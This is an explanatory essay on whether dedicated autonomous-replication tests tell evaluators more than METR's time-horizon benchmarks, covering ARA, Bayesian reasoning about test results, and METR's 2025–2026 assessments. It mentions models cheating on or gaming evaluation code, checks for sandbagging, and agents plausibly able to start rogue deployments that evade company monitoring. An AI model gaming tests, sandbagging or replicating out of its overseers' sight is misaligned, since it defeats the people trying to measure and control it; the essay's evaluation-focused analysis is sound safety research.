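# Do dedicated replication tests tell evaluators more than general task-horizon benchmarks?

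## Replication tests and time horizons: what each one measures

Autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains computing power, sets up a working copy of itself on it and keeps running, all without human help. Evaluators want to know how close a system is to doing this, because a system that could run large numbers of copies on machines outside people's control would be much harder to limit or switch off. They can set replication, or steps towards it, as a task and see how far the system gets. Or they can measure how long a task the system can complete in general, mostly in software work, and infer from that how close it is to replicating. Independent testers already publish the general measurement for many leading models, so a dedicated replication test is worth running only if evaluators learn something from it that they could not have inferred.

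### Agents, weights and the ability to replicate

A language model is stored as files containing its weights, the numerical parameters, usually billions of them, that training produces. Anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model. An AI system that copies itself therefore has to transfer its weights to another machine and run them there.

A model by itself only produces output such as text. To make it act, developers put it in a harness (often called a "scaffold" in the literature), which is software that lets the model run commands, use tools and keep notes. The harness shows the model a goal and a list of possible actions, carries out the action the model picks, adds the result to the model's input, and repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. The model and harness together make an AI agent. Any score measures both, and the same model can score higher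 with a better harness.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, used the name autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, for the ability of an AI system to acquire resources, create copies of itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. On their account a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things on its own:

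- make money;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and make improvements to itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The last item is important because an ordinary computer worm also copies itself, but it stops when it meets a situation its author did not foresee.

A system can count as capable of ARA without being able to steal its own weights from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left this ability off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still help to bound the risk after a leak or theft, when the system might have ready access to its weights and the people holding them might have trained it further for ARA.

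The organisation behind that work, then called ARC Evals and now METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR also uses the term "rogue replication" for a threat model (an account of how harm could come about) in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to operate independently of humans, maintain those resources, and keep humans from shutting them down. ARA is an ability that a test can look for in a single system, but whether rogue replication happens also depends on outside conditions, such as who gets hold of the weights and how hard anyone tries to stop the copies.

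Whether a system replicates also depends on whether it would try. Kinniment and colleagues set out to test only ability. Their agents ran on GPT-4 and Claude, which OpenAI and Anthropic had trained to refuse unethical requests, and the agents often refused. A human overseer then edited out the refusal and let the run continue. In one long run this happened ten times, at about 6% of the agent's actions. A time horizon also measures ability, so a high score on either kind of test doesn't show whether the system would replicate unprompted.

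A dedicated replication test can be a component test, in which the system attempts one step separately from the others, or an end-to-end test, in which it must complete the whole sequence in a single run. The 2023 suite consisted mostly of component tests. Its twelve tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to installing an open-source language model on a rented server, and a human judge marked each one as complete, partially complete or not complete. That year's agents completed only the easiest tasks. Such tests show which steps a particular agent can carry out under particular conditions, including whether the testers gave it an account and money to start with.

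### From timed tasks to a time horizon

General task-horizon benchmarks produce a single number, the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which evaluators estimate that the model succeeds 50% of the time (or 80%, for a stricter version). METR researchers introduced the measure in March 2025, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes how to compute it.

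The first ingredient is a large set of tasks of very different lengths. The paper drew 170 of them from three sources.

| Task set | Tasks used | Skilled-human time | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps, such as picking the right file or completing a word of code |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
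| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended research engineering in machine learning |

A one-minute task might be looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia. One task of about an hour is writing a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor. All the tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results. METR (2026) has since enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, with all additions from HCAST, and increased the number that would take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

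Next, METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they did the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work, and used researchers' estimates instead of timings for 21 HCAST tasks. In RE-Bench, everyone gets eight hours, and an agent has to reach the average human score at about that point. The enlarged suite relies more on estimates for its longest tasks, since METR has human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest.

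Then the agents attempt the same tasks with the same tools, about eight times each in the original paper. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and a partial score counts as a success if it meets a human target. Each point on an agent's plot shows the human time for one task and the agent's success rate on it. Success rates fall as tasks get longer.

The last step is to draw a smooth curve through that cloud. Kwa and colleagues use a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

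P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls off around h. The fitting procedure finds the h and b that best match the agent's record, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. With logarithms in base 2, the difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings from t to h. When t equals h, this difference is zero and P is one half for any b.

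The method is adapted from the statistics of human testing, where a similar curve relates a person's chance of answering a question correctly to their ability and the question's difficulty. Test designers normally estimate difficulty from test-takers' answers. Kwa and colleagues instead set each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of human working time, so they can compute an agent's horizon without using other agents' results.

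Some invented numbers show how to read the curve. Suppose that a model has h = 4 hours and b = 0.6.

- On a 1-hour task, two doublings below the horizon, the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, and P = 1 / (1 + 0.30), or about 77%.
- On a 4-hour task, P is 50%.
- On a 16-hour task, two doublings above the horizon, the exponent is +1.2, and P = 1 / (1 + 3.32), or about 23%.

This imaginary model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. It fails on almost a quarter of one-hour tasks and still completes almost a quarter of sixteen-hour ones. Solving the same equation for P = 80% gives an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. That gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. When failure has serious consequences, the steepness of the decline matters as much as the 50% horizon. If b were 2 instead of 0.6,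 the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the model would succeed on 98% of one-hour tasks and only 2% of sixteen-hour ones.

### Reading a horizon correctly

The hours in a four-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, and they measure how hard the task is. They do not mean that the system can work alone for four hours, which is the usual misreading and one that METR corrects in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its current figures. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a "four-hour" task may occupy the agent for much less than four hours. In a METR note published in January 2026, one of the paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

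On METR's definition, a task is long only if its work is serial, meaning that each step depends on what went before. Debugging a complicated system is an example when every repair exposes a new fault. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are just a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could be split among a thousand workers. A self-copying system would presumably have to keep going for weeks or months, but it would not necessarily need a time horizon that long. If keeping itself running consists of many short, separate chores, a much lower horizon might be enough, provided that the system can also recover from the occasional failure. If it involves long chains of dependent work, the system would need a horizon as long as those chains.

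The human in the comparison is also someone skilled but new to the job, so a "four-hour" task is one that takes such a person four hours. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few problems from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers.

Nor does a 50% success rate mean that every task at the horizon is a coin toss. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. An evaluator who knows only that some replication step would take a person two hours cannot tell from the horizon which of those groups it would fall into. (At the top of the range the number itself becomes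 doubtful, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.)

### Two approaches from one organisation

Dedicated replication tests came first, with the ARA evaluation that ARC Evals published in 2023. Kinniment and colleagues justified it partly by arguing that existing benchmarks revealed little about what an agent could do in the world, because they mostly consisted of short, self-contained exercises such as multiple-choice questions and programming contests. The time-horizon paper of March 2025 came from the same organisation, and Megan Kinniment and Elizabeth Barnes co-wrote both papers. The later paper had the broader aim of putting models of vastly different strength on one scale, from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, at around 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also name self-replication outside human control among the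 dangerous actions that make general capability worth tracking.

The time-horizon measure weakens part of the original case for replication tests. A general score based on agents doing hours of connected technical work is much closer to replication than a multiple-choice exam was, and evaluators have begun to rely on it. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it reported a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes alongside its judgement that the model was a low-risk increment for rogue replication. This raises the question of what evaluators can still learn from a replication test if they already know a model's time horizon.

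## Deciding what would count as added information

Suppose two models both have a four-hour time horizon, and an evaluator has to judge whether either could replicate. On the general-competence view, replication is long-task software competence applied to one particular goal, so the evaluator would reach the same judgment about both models and treat any difference in their replication scores as noise. On the distinct-capability view, replication also needs skills, or a degree of reliability, that general benchmarks do not measure. Two models with equal horizons could then differ in replication ability, and that difference would appear in repeated tests.

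One round of testing cannot settle which view is right, because an agent's success varies from run to run and two models will almost always get somewhat different scores. To see whether the differences last, evaluators could test ten models with similar horizons, then test them again on fresh replication tasks. If the distinct-capability view is right, the models that did well the first time will mostly do well again. Under the general-competence view, the first ranking will not help predict the second.

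Even a lasting difference needs careful interpretation, because evaluators measure the horizon with error too. METR put the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. (Much of that error comes from the choice of tasks and affects all models alike, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the interval suggests.) A model that beats others of its measured horizon on a replication test may therefore be more capable in general, with a horizon that was underestimated. The replication test would improve the evaluator's estimate in that case, but so would another batch of ordinary software tasks. To support the distinct-capability view, replication tasks have to add more information than the same number of extra general tasks would.

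### The case for each view

The simplest argument for the general-competence view is that replication depends on general abilities. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk report, lists coding, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following, knowledge and agentic skill as the abilities an agent needs to copy itself. Developers already measure all of these for other reasons.

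A stronger argument is that benchmark scores move together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety measured anything besides general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to medical exam questions, and put the scores on a common scale. They then computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. That one number accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on this component.

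Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. MT-Bench, which researchers used to measure how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with the general component. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. They also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be distinct. This weakens any untested argument that replication must be distinct because it involves money, servers and evasion, since similarly plausible arguments had failed for other benchmarks.

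The study did not examine replication, so it doesn't settle the question there. Its capability benchmarks were made up of short problems, and its models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to others hundreds of times larger. Across such a wide range, almost any test will correlate with general ability. Evaluators usually need to distinguish between similar models, where general ability explains much less of the variation in scores.

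The best argument for the distinct-capability view is that a time horizon is a kind of average, whereas replication depends heavily on the weakest step. In a general benchmark, strength on some tasks makes up for weakness on others, so two models can have the same average but different weak points. But a system that cannot get past an identity check may never obtain a server, however well it writes code.

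METR's observations lend the weakest-step argument some support. It reports that agents able to solve many hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. It also expects rogue replication to demand much more robustness than its benchmark does, since the system would be up against fraud-prevention teams and the police. But a missing skill blocks replication only if the system has no way around it. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post by a researcher at ARC Evals, points out that a system might hire people to do a step that it could not do itself.

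METR treats benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what an agent could do in the world, because agents rarely do as well in real settings as they do on benchmarks. An upper bound is enough to conclude that a model with a ten-minute horizon is very unlikely to replicate, and people on both sides can agree on that. They disagree about models with horizons long enough to make replication possible, because a long horizon might be necessary for replication without being sufficient.

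### METR's choice in 2024

METR had to choose between dedicated replication tests and general benchmarks when it decided where to put its effort. It published two posts on the subject in 2024, "An update on our general capability evaluations" in August and "The Rogue Replication Threat Model", by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, in November. By then it was building a general set of tasks, which Barnes described in a talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions*.

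In its November post, METR gave a specific replication threshold (a defined level of ability at which the danger would begin) lower priority than evaluating core abilities such as adaptation and general autonomy. It still took the threat seriously. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary of the post, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down stealthy clusters of rogue AI systems.

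The ordering makes sense if effort is scarce, since a general measurement helps assess several dangers at once. METR's later assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used the same time horizon to judge two threat models: rogue replication, and AI systems that speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. A replication threshold would have helped with only one of them. Such a threshold is also hard to define. *Autonomous replication and adaptation* tried to do so and concluded that a full laboratory assessment was possible in theory but would be expensive and involve many tricky judgement calls.

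Because METR's tasks are broad, they are not closely tied to specific threat models, as its *Autonomy evals guide* from the same year acknowledges. The guide describes them as measuring something more like professional engineering and research ability across many fields. METR wanted more tasks that corresponded to the steps of concrete threats. Its choice in 2024 is therefore weak evidence for the general-competence view, because an organisation can measure general autonomy first and still expect to learn something from a replication test.

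### A definition

Let R stand for the claim that a system can replicate, H for its measured time horizon, and T for its result on a replication test. The test adds information about R only if

P(R | H, T) ≠ P(R | H)

for at least one result that the test could give. The left side is the probability that the system can replicate, given both its horizon and its test result, and the right side is the probability given the horizon alone.

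A replication test could predict replication ability very well by itself and still add nothing for an evaluator who already knows the horizon. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability quite well among schoolchildren, because both increase with age, but it doesn't help predict how well a child reads once you know the child's age. A poor correlation between replication scores and horizons isn't enough to show added information either, because random scores would also correlate poorly with horizons. Ren and colleagues give a similar warning about their method, that a low correlation with general capability does not show that a benchmark is any good.

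The definition also requires that R mean something apart from the test. If evaluators define replication ability as passing the test, the test is informative by definition and they learn nothing about the world from it. *Autonomous replication and adaptation* proposes an independent meaning, based on a hypothetical system in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a copy of its own weights and harness, and some money. The system meets the threshold if it can pay its own way, create copies of itself and become plausibly resilient to people who oppose it, under generally favourable circumstances and without very large changes in the world around it.

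No laboratory can check all of that directly, so the author makes simplifying assumptions. One is that a system that can go from one copy to a few could also go from a few to many. Another is that resilience only has to be plausible, since testers can't find out in a laboratory whether a system would avoid being shut down. Even a very good replication test therefore measures R indirectly and can give the wrong answer.

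### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how much a test with known error rates would change an evaluator's estimate. Suppose that 90% of systems that can replicate pass the test, as do 10% of those that can't. Suppose also that, knowing only a system's task horizon, the evaluator puts the chance that it can replicate at 20%.

Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 200 can replicate and 800 cannot. Of the 200, 180 pass the test and 20 fail. Of the 800, 80 pass and 720 fail. That makes 260 passes, 180 of them from capable systems, so a pass raises the chance from 20% to 180/260, or 69%. There are 740 failures, only 20 of them from capable systems, so a failure lowers the chance to 20/740, or about 3%. This is Bayes' theorem worked out by counting:

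P(R | H, pass) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

The same test does much less when the horizon has nearly settled the question already.

| Chance from the horizon alone | How often such a system passes | Chance after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 86% | 99% | 68% |

When the horizon implies a 2% chance of replication ability, so few systems are capable that most passes are false alarms, and a pass raises the probability only to 16%. When it implies 95%, most of the systems that fail are capable ones that happened to fail, so a failure lowers the probability only to 68%. In every row, a pass multiplies the odds of replication ability by nine and a failure divides them by nine. This changes the probability a lot only when it starts near the middle, so a replication test matters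 most when the general score leaves real doubt.

The arithmetic assumes that the 90% and 10% rates hold among systems with the same horizon, and proponents of the two views would disagree about whether they do. A test could easily achieve those rates across all the models of the past few years just because strong models pass it and weak ones fail. But among models with a four-hour horizon, capable and incapable systems might pass the same test equally often. A test result would then multiply the odds in every row of the table by one, leaving them unchanged. To find out, evaluators have to compare replication scores and horizons on the same models.

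The 20% can also come from two kinds of doubt. Perhaps a fifth of models with that horizon can replicate and the rest can't, as the distinct-capability view would allow. Or perhaps either all of them can or none can, and the evaluator doesn't know how long a horizon replication requires. A test adds information in the second case too, even though the general-competence view is then correct, but mainly at the beginning. Once evaluators have tested a few models and found roughly where the ability appears, they can predict the next model's result from its horizon. In the first case, models with equal horizons differ, so every new model needs its own test.

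### How far to trust a pass or a failure

Nobody knows the true error rates of a replication test, and there is reason to think that 90% detection is generous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and calls for better methods of drawing out abilities that a model has but doesn't readily show. If the test detects replication ability only 60% of the time, with false alarms still at 10%, a model's failure lowers the chance that it can replicate from 20% to 10%, instead of to 3%.

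In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed how well existing experiments support conclusions of this kind. They rated 19 studies on whether each measured the intended property, covered its full scope, and had results that would carry over to real deployment. None received a high rating on the last point. Two of the studies concerned autonomous replication. One gave weak evidence for the ability and the other weak evidence against it, so Uuk and colleagues classed the overall case as "speculative". Their review covers systems released up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what the newest models can do. Calibration is a more lasting problem, because evaluators can't learn a test's error rates without knowing which systems can replicate in the world, and no responsible experimenter would release a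 system to find out.

Evaluators can reason about which kind of error a task is likely to produce. *Autonomous replication and adaptation* separates tasks that nearly any system capable of replication should manage from harder, borderline ones that such a system might not need to manage. Suppose that 98% of capable systems and 60% of incapable ones pass one of the easier tasks. If evaluators initially put the chance that a system can replicate at 20%, a failure lowers it to about 1%, while a pass raises it only to 29%. The post's author reaches the same conclusion without numbers, noting that a system that completes all the easier tasks may still be far from able to replicate. On borderline tasks, a pass tends to be more informative than a failure. Failing any single one proves little, but the author thinks success on even a few would justify a closer investigation.

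### Finding the failing step and changing a decision

Besides improving the estimate of P(R), a replication test can show where a system gets stuck. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that GPT-5's horizon was far shorter than the weeks that replication was estimated to require. It then lists where systems still fell short: passing identity checks, setting up copies that keep running, and getting past realistic security. The horizon gives a rough idea of how far away replication is, but it can't show which of these obstacles remain. Dedicated suites can, if their designers break replication into its parts, as Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues did in *RepliBench* for the UK's AI Security Institute.

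Knowing which step a model fails can be useful even when it hardly changes the overall probability that the model can replicate. Suppose two models each have a 5% chance of being able to replicate, one because it cannot install its own weights and the other because it cannot pass cloud companies' identity checks. Those checks are the main protection against the second model, so an evaluator would want to know about any plan to relax them. They matter less for the first model for now, and the evaluator would want to watch for progress in handling large models instead. An evaluator who looked only at P(R | H), which is the same for both models, would miss this difference.

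A test may also change what somebody does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the value of an evaluation ultimately depends on whether its findings influence deployment decisions and safeguards. By that standard, a test can add information in the sense of the definition and still be worthless in practice. Suppose that a developer will put a model under extra security whenever the chance that it can replicate is above 10%. With the 90% and 10% error rates from the table:

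- If the horizon implies 20%, the extra security applies by default, and a failed test (3%) would lift it.
- If the horizon implies 2%, there is no extra security by default, but a pass (16%) would bring it in. About one such system in nine would pass.
- If the horizon implies 95%, the extra security stays whatever the result, and the test cannot change the decision.

The 2% case shows that how unsure an evaluator feels is not quite the right guide to whether a test is worth running. An evaluator who is 98% sure that a model can't replicate may still have good reason to test it, because a pass would raise the chance that it can above the developer's 10% limit. If the limit were 50%, the same pass would not change how the developer handled the model.

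## Estimating replication ability from a time horizon

To use Bayes' theorem, an evaluator who has only a time horizon must estimate a starting probability from it. METR did something close to this in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured the model's horizon, projected how long the horizons of OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, and then judged whether a system at the top of that projection could manage rogue replication, without giving a percentage. METR's conclusion about replication depends mostly on that last step, which is a judgment rather than a statistical estimate like the first two.

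### Measuring the model

Using its original 170 tasks, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes. These were only slightly longer than the horizons of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, at 2 hours 17 minutes and 26 minutes. METR mainly wanted to know whether the model was on trend, because projecting a trend forward makes little sense if the latest model has broken it. The result fell between the predictions of METR's long-run trend, in which horizons double every seven months, and a more recent trend, in which they double every four months.

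METR then looked for reasons why 2 hours 42 minutes might be much too low. Removing seven tasks that reviewers found broken or ambiguous raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting the model's cheating runs as successes gave 3 hours 50 minutes. Both changes together gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval reaching 17.4 hours. With OpenAI's own Codex harness, the horizon seemed to fall below an hour. METR also gave the model two software projects that would each take a programmer more than 20 hours, and it failed all five attempts at both.

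The model might also have done badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. METR checked 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning and found no sign of this, though it described its evidence as weak. Some of its confidence rested on OpenAI's statements, which METR did not verify, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR had first used a checklist of such statements for GPT-5, and it warned in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable.

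### Projecting six months ahead

METR looked ahead because a model can cause harm inside a company, or after a theft, before the public ever sees it. Its GPT-5 assessment in August had looked ahead too, but without a date. METR had concluded that "further incremental development" was unlikely to lead to rogue replication, and it defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. In November METR acknowledged that this definition risked being circular. If the next model improves by more than that, the conclusion simply doesn't apply to it, and nobody can tell until they have measured the model. METR therefore switched to a fixed period of six months, and projected the horizon as follows:

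1. It resampled its data, drawing results at random so that some appeared several times and others not at all. Each resample gave a slightly different horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past few years.
2. Within each resample, it extended the horizon into the future at that growth rate. It started the growth 60 days early, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in private for some time before the release.
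3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, so that only one in forty was higher.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. A rough calculation helps explain that figure. The horizon had about seven months to grow, five until April and two from the 60-day shift. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes, it would reach 5 hours 24 minutes if it doubled every seven months and about 9 hours if it doubled every four. The worst case is higher because it is a high percentile. Starting at the top of the confidence interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, and doubling every four months would give 19.6 hours.

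METR chose 20 hours as its outer bound because it believed most extrapolations of the trend would stay below that. OpenAI had given METR confidential information about the assumptions behind this figure, so outsiders can't fully check it. METR said the bound assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power. It had been making forecasts of this kind for only about eight months.

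### From twenty hours to a judgement about replication

According to METR, a system with a 20-hour horizon would probably still fail more than half the time on longer tasks, such as writing a text adventure game to a specification. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, or five hours, so it would fail more than one in five of METR's day-long tasks.

METR then allowed for the difference between benchmarks and ordinary work. In its early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although the best models already had time horizons of about an hour. METR also allowed for the fraud teams and police that a rogue system would face, and concluded that rogue replication looked "very unlikely" for on-trend models over the next six months.

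These are sensible points, but METR did not use a replication task anywhere in its argument. It did not estimate how many hours of skilled work replication would take, or give a horizon at which it would start to worry. One of its examples of a task longer than 20 hours was setting up a language model to run in a way that survives hardware failures. This comes close to replication, since a self-copying system might well need to do it, but METR had not built the task and described it as entirely hypothetical.

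METR's argument about AI research in the same report is more rigorous. It asked whether on-trend agents could make AI researchers ten times faster, and noted that people have to review and correct the code that agents write. If reviewing takes more than a tenth of the time that writing the code would have taken, a tenfold speed-up is impossible unless the agents can work almost unsupervised. The numbers are disputable, but they connect the ability to the danger. METR offered no such connection for replication, so readers have to trust its judgment from experience that 20 hours falls short.

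Suppose replication consists of ten five-hour jobs, and the system has an 80% chance of completing each. If a single failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the system can try each job twice, and the second try is independent of the first, it completes each job 96% of the time and all ten about 66% of the time. Its time horizon is the same in both cases. In practice, second tries help less than this, because agents often fail the same task every time. METR's appeal to adversarial conditions is in effect a claim that many failures would be final. That may be right, since a cloud company that catches a fraudulent account is likely to close it. But a longer list of software tasks would not test the claim, because it is about the world outside the benchmark.

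### How the forecast turned out

METR's forecast was about OpenAI's models, so it should be checked against their time horizons. Several of these figures come from secondary sources. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, and Aigazine gives about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT-5.3-Codex figure may be slightly high, because in March 2026 METR corrected an error in its method that lowered the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article labelled as AI-generated, gives 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 under METR's usual rules.

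| Model | Developer | 50% horizon | When METR reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 2 h 42 min | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | about 5.9 h | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | about 6.5 h | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5.7 h | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | about 11.3 h (METR does not consider this robust) | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | about 12 h | February 2026 |
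| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Anthropic | at least 16 h | May 2026 |

On these figures, the forecast held. By April 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured for an OpenAI model was about half of METR's worst-case forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had since enlarged its task set and some older models scored higher on the new one. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists GPT-5 at 3 hours, up from the 2 hours 17 minutes METR originally reported. Some of the apparent growth since November therefore comes from the change of tasks, which makes the forecast look, if anything, more cautious.

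Private models complicate this, because METR meant its bound to cover whatever OpenAI had internally. METR had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 when it last updated its list in May. GPT-5.6 Sol is a borderline case. METR reported on it on 26 June, and METR's own 60-day allowance goes back to late April, so OpenAI might already have had a comparable model when the forecast period ended. One of the three horizons METR published for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, would still be under the worst case, but the other two are far above 20 hours.

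Anthropic's models show how little a forecast about OpenAI covers, though they can't refute it. In February, three months after METR's report, Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to the worst case for April. By May, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so readers could no longer rely on "under 20 hours" as a statement about AI in general. A public concerned about rogue replication has to worry about the most capable model, whichever company built it.

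OpenAI's models seem to have passed a 20-hour time horizon within the year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new round of measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task lengths are doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, that is about fifteen times what METR had measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a year earlier, though on different tasks. The account is second-hand and gives no confidence interval, but it would have to overstate the figure by a factor of two for the true value to be 20 hours.

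### What METR has said about replication since

METR had earlier judged that a time horizon of 20 hours is too short for rogue replication, and its published assessments in 2026 mostly address that question indirectly. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but gave no verdict on rogue replication. It said that for current models a lack of capability limits the risk of a catastrophic loss of control more than good alignment does, which suggests that it still thought the necessary abilities were missing. METR considered the time horizon unreliable for this model, so it based its assessment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

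The closest thing to an update is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. It assesses whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, inside an AI company. There they would not have to rent servers or earn money, but would have to avoid the company's monitoring. METR judged that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

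In November 2025, METR argued, largely from experience with weaker agents, that working against opponents would require abilities that coding benchmarks don't capture. Its 2026 findings give that judgement some support. METR reported that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. Those weaknesses, which remained despite a longer time horizon, matter for replication because METR's definition of rogue replication includes surviving a determined shutdown.

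METR based this conclusion on much more than a time horizon. It drew on six benchmarks, information from the companies, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It did not expect the conclusion to last, because it predicted that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The new measurements in November concern AI research instead. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tasks such as designing new AI evaluations, where METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. This is further evidence of weak judgement, but it cannot be used to determine a replication threshold.

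### Too few long tasks

To measure a horizon, evaluators need tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Once a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the test is saturated, and evaluators can no longer tell how much more the model can do. By the end of February 2026, METR was describing its enlarged task set as "nearly saturated" in another *Progress Report* (2026). Only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

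The confidence intervals show this effect. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the interval extended a factor of 2.2 either side of the estimate. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and 5.5 above it. The lower end is about as precise as before because there are plenty of shorter tasks to constrain it, but the upper end is less precise.

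A safety argument like METR's depends on the upper end of the interval. For its worst case, METR used the 97.5th percentile, which is the top of a 95% interval. For Claude Opus 4.6, that percentile was 66 hours on the day of the measurement, before any allowance for growth or private models. The procedure that gave a bound below 20 hours in November 2025 therefore could not have given one that low for the leading model three months later, regardless of the model's true ability.

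METR had anticipated this in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, where it calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. That horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven suspect tasks. METR intended this as a minimum for how far its tasks could measure, so longer horizons might still have been measurable. But its bound of 20 hours was beyond the range where it had shown that the tasks worked.

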